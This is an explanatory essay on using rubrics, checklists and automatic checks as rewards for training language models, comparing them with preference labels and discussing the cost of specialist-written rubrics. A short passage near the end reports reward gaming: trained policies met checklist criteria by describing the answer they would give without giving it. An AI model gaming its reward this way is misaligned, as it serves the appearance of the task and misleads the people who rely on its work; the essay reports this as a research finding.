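They do for some tasks. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, so nobody has to compare two answers. For less clear-cut tasks, such as medical advice, a language model can grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Small models trained on such grades improved in two experiments from 2025. But somebody has to write the criteria, which can take a specialist hours per task. Several newer methods also use preference labels to work out which criteria are right.

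### Automatic checks

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can give the policy a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs neither preference labels nor a reward model.

Developers can also use checks to make preference pairs. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the original request. Nobody has to label the pair, but a reward model can learn only the condition from it, and the second poem may be the better poem.

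A check on the final answer gives full reward to a policy that reaches the right answer by luck through faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty steps in maths. It also cites an experiment in which using automatic checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

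Tests can be wrong, too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after it audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. According to Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The ferocious AI data companies"), 59.4% of those problems had serious faults. A policy trained against a test that rejects correct code learns not to write that code.

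### Scoring a summary with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. An automatic check is the special case with one item. The researchers gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a likely mistake 0.9.

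Take an invented news article about a town that is closing a bridge for repairs. A rubric with those weights might score two summaries like this:

| Item | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the closing date | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the reason for the closure | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the detour | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes no claim that is missing from the article | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
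| Has no more than 50 words | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75** | **2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72** |

A program can count the words, and a language model judges the other four items.

The reward is again a single number, and the training algorithm receives only the 0.75. But the developer can see that Summary A scored higher despite an invented claim. If that seems wrong, the developer can raise the weight of the fourth item to 1.5 without anyone labelling a new pair. Summary A then scores 0.64 and Summary B scores 0.76.

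Earlier systems, such as Sparrow, used rules that covered many prompts. In 2024 OpenAI trained models for safety with rule-based rewards, in which a language model checked whether short statements about a reply were true, such as that a refusal was judgmental. The rubrics in the experiments below instead have separate items for each prompt.

### Medical answers

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly from reference answers. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to grade.

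A further experiment compared sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which doctors had written 48,000 criteria. The researchers trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
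| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were about as useful as those written by the doctors, provided the model had a reference answer. Much of the benefit came from the reference answer, which raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7% without any rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly beat using the reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points.

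HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the test favours a policy trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this bias, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 7% higher (in relative terms) than one trained on plain ratings. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on preference labels, so it can't show whether rubrics are better than comparisons.

The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which is less transparent than adding up the items. The weights mattered little. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

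### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A 72-billion-parameter model used good and bad answers to each of 130,000 user requests to list the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored two new answers 25 times on every item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they included the program's result in the average.

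The answer with the higher weighted score became the preferred one, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. So the checklist replaced the human labeller, while the training still used preferences. Other versions of the policy trained on pairs chosen by two public reward models, or by the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist:

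| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

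(IFEval scores are for strict marking of whole prompts, and AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.)

The checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. On IFEval, the gain was only 0.1 points with strict marking, but 2.3 with looser marking. Skywork did better than the checklists on the other two tests, which compare answers to more general requests, so the paper's title is too strong.

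The clearest result is in the last two rows, where the same judge gave much more useful preferences when it had a checklist. Without one, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of fragments in several languages.

The comparison with reward models is less fair, because both reward models were ready-made and had been trained on other models' answers. A better test would collect new preference labels on this policy's answers and train a reward model on them. The comparison also doesn't hold human labeling costs equal, because other people had already paid for the reward models' labels.

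The checklists needed no human labels, but grading took about 92 hours on eight processors. At a hypothetical $4 per processor-hour, grading would cost about $2,900, or just over 2 cents per request. Human comparisons for 130,000 requests would cost $1.2 million at the price in the worked example.

### What a specialist's rubric costs

AI labs still pay people to write rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam for lawyers. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that the jobs Mercor recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour. One advert offered psychiatry experts up to $350 to design clinical scenarios and evaluate answers against medical standards. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports $400 for civil rights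 lawyers, though that rate is for AI training in general.

Josh Dzieza wrote about the writer described earlier, whose tasks took several hours each, in a feature for The Verge. He also found people whose job was to grade other workers' rubrics, which adds to the cost of each rubric. A retail expert he interviewed had to think up requests a model would fail, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

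Huang and Wang report that experts split certain tasks into 40 or 50 rubric items, and a few into more than 100. The Chinese company UniPat has a collection of 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with about 22 items each, or roughly 70,000 in total. If an item takes five minutes to write and check, a 22-item rubric takes nearly two hours and a 100-item rubric takes more than eight.

Mercor's contractors could have written at most about 7,800 rubrics a day in January 2026, if each rubric took three hours and they did nothing else. Mercor was then paying them about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 23,000 hours of work a day.

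The figures above allow only a rough estimate of how many hours of comparisons a rubric replaces, because neither 2025 experiment measured this. At $105 an hour, a three-hour rubric costs $315. In the same time, the specialist could compare 36 pairs of short answers or nine pairs of long ones. Rubrics for 3,500 prompts, the number in the HealthBench experiment, would cost $1.1 million. If three specialists judged each pair and 80% of pairs were kept, the same money would buy about 34,000 comparisons of short answers or 8,400 of long ones.

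Whether a developer should buy rubrics or comparisons depends on how it will use them. A rubric can grade any number of answers to its prompt, including those of later policies, so it doesn't go out of date the way comparisons do. But it covers only that prompt, while a reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Rubrics therefore suit a limited set of difficult tasks that the policy will attempt many times in training. To test which is the better purchase, researchers could pay two similar groups of doctors for the same number of hours, one to write rubrics and the other to compare answers, and then test the resulting policies.

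### Why not let models write all the rubrics?

The HealthBench result suggests that developers could do without the specialists if they already had good reference answers. But in both 2025 experiments, a stronger model supplied the criteria for a weaker one, and a laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to supply them. Dzieza reports that some laboratories want rubrics only for tasks that their models can't yet do, and this may be the reason.

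Rubrics written by models can also contain mistakes. One science question in the training data asks how "immulcifiers" (presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. One item in its rubric requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work, and that item has a weight of 4, while the most important items have a weight of 5. An answer that questioned the word could lose points.

A policy can also meet the criteria without giving a good answer. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes described the answer they would give instead of giving it. The researchers added a maximum-weight item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly. The fix was simple, but somebody had to read the new outputs to discover the problem, just as somebody has to when a reward model goes wrong. The checklists also worked poorly for judging safety.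 Their scores matched the labels on 71.4% of the safety pairs in RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and the researchers say their method isn't a substitute for safety training.

Some qualities are hard to put into words. Huang and Wang give the example of an assistant that arranges a business trip. A program can confirm that the assistant sent an email, but whether the trip was well planned depends on how the travellers experience it. Company records may show what an experienced employee did but not why. A specialist could write "the schedule is comfortable" as a rubric item, but judging a schedule by it would still require knowing what people find comfortable. Comparisons can provide this information because people can choose the better schedule without explaining their choice.

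### Rubrics that depend on preference labels

Several methods from 2026 use preference labels to train or select rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another uses it to judge two answers. Both models are trained on whether the verdict matches a preference label. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the rubric writer a reward of 1 if its rubric produces the same ranking as people did and −1 otherwise. To discourage padding, the shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 when the successful rubrics average at least five items.

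*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers images as well as text, has a model write five rubrics for each labelled pair and keeps those that agree with the label. This filter is weak by itself, because a rubric that ranked answers at random would pass half the time, and at least one of five such rubrics would pass 97% of the time. The method then merges related criteria from many pairs, which may remove some of the rubrics that passed by chance.

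Testing a rubric on other pairs is more reliable. If labels are right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for summaries, a perfect rubric would agree with about 84 of 100 new labels, and one no better than chance would agree with about 50. At $2.50 each, 100 labels cost $250, so a developer can cheaply find out whether a general rubric is any good. Rubrics for single prompts are harder to test one by one, but the developer can use the same 100 labels to test the model that writes them.

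*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns the weights of rubric items from preference pairs and lets developers see how much each item contributed to a score. *C2* (2026) trains a judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics, made from 5,000 pairs that a language model had labelled. This 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 78.5% accuracy, matching an ordinary judge that used rubrics from a model four times as large. Rubrics that the ordinary judge wrote itself made it less accurate.

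### What preference labels are still for

Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huang and Wang that people were once paid to label images and later to choose the better of several answers. He said the workers now write solutions and scoring criteria, and often have doctorates. Lambert likewise reports that much of the other human data that laboratories collect is prompts and very difficult tasks.

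Developers still collect comparisons. Lambert describes preference data as central to RLHF and hard to replace. Some of it comes from users instead of paid labellers. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and developers can use such choices to train a model or only to evaluate it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request and, according to Lambert, train on the ones people select.
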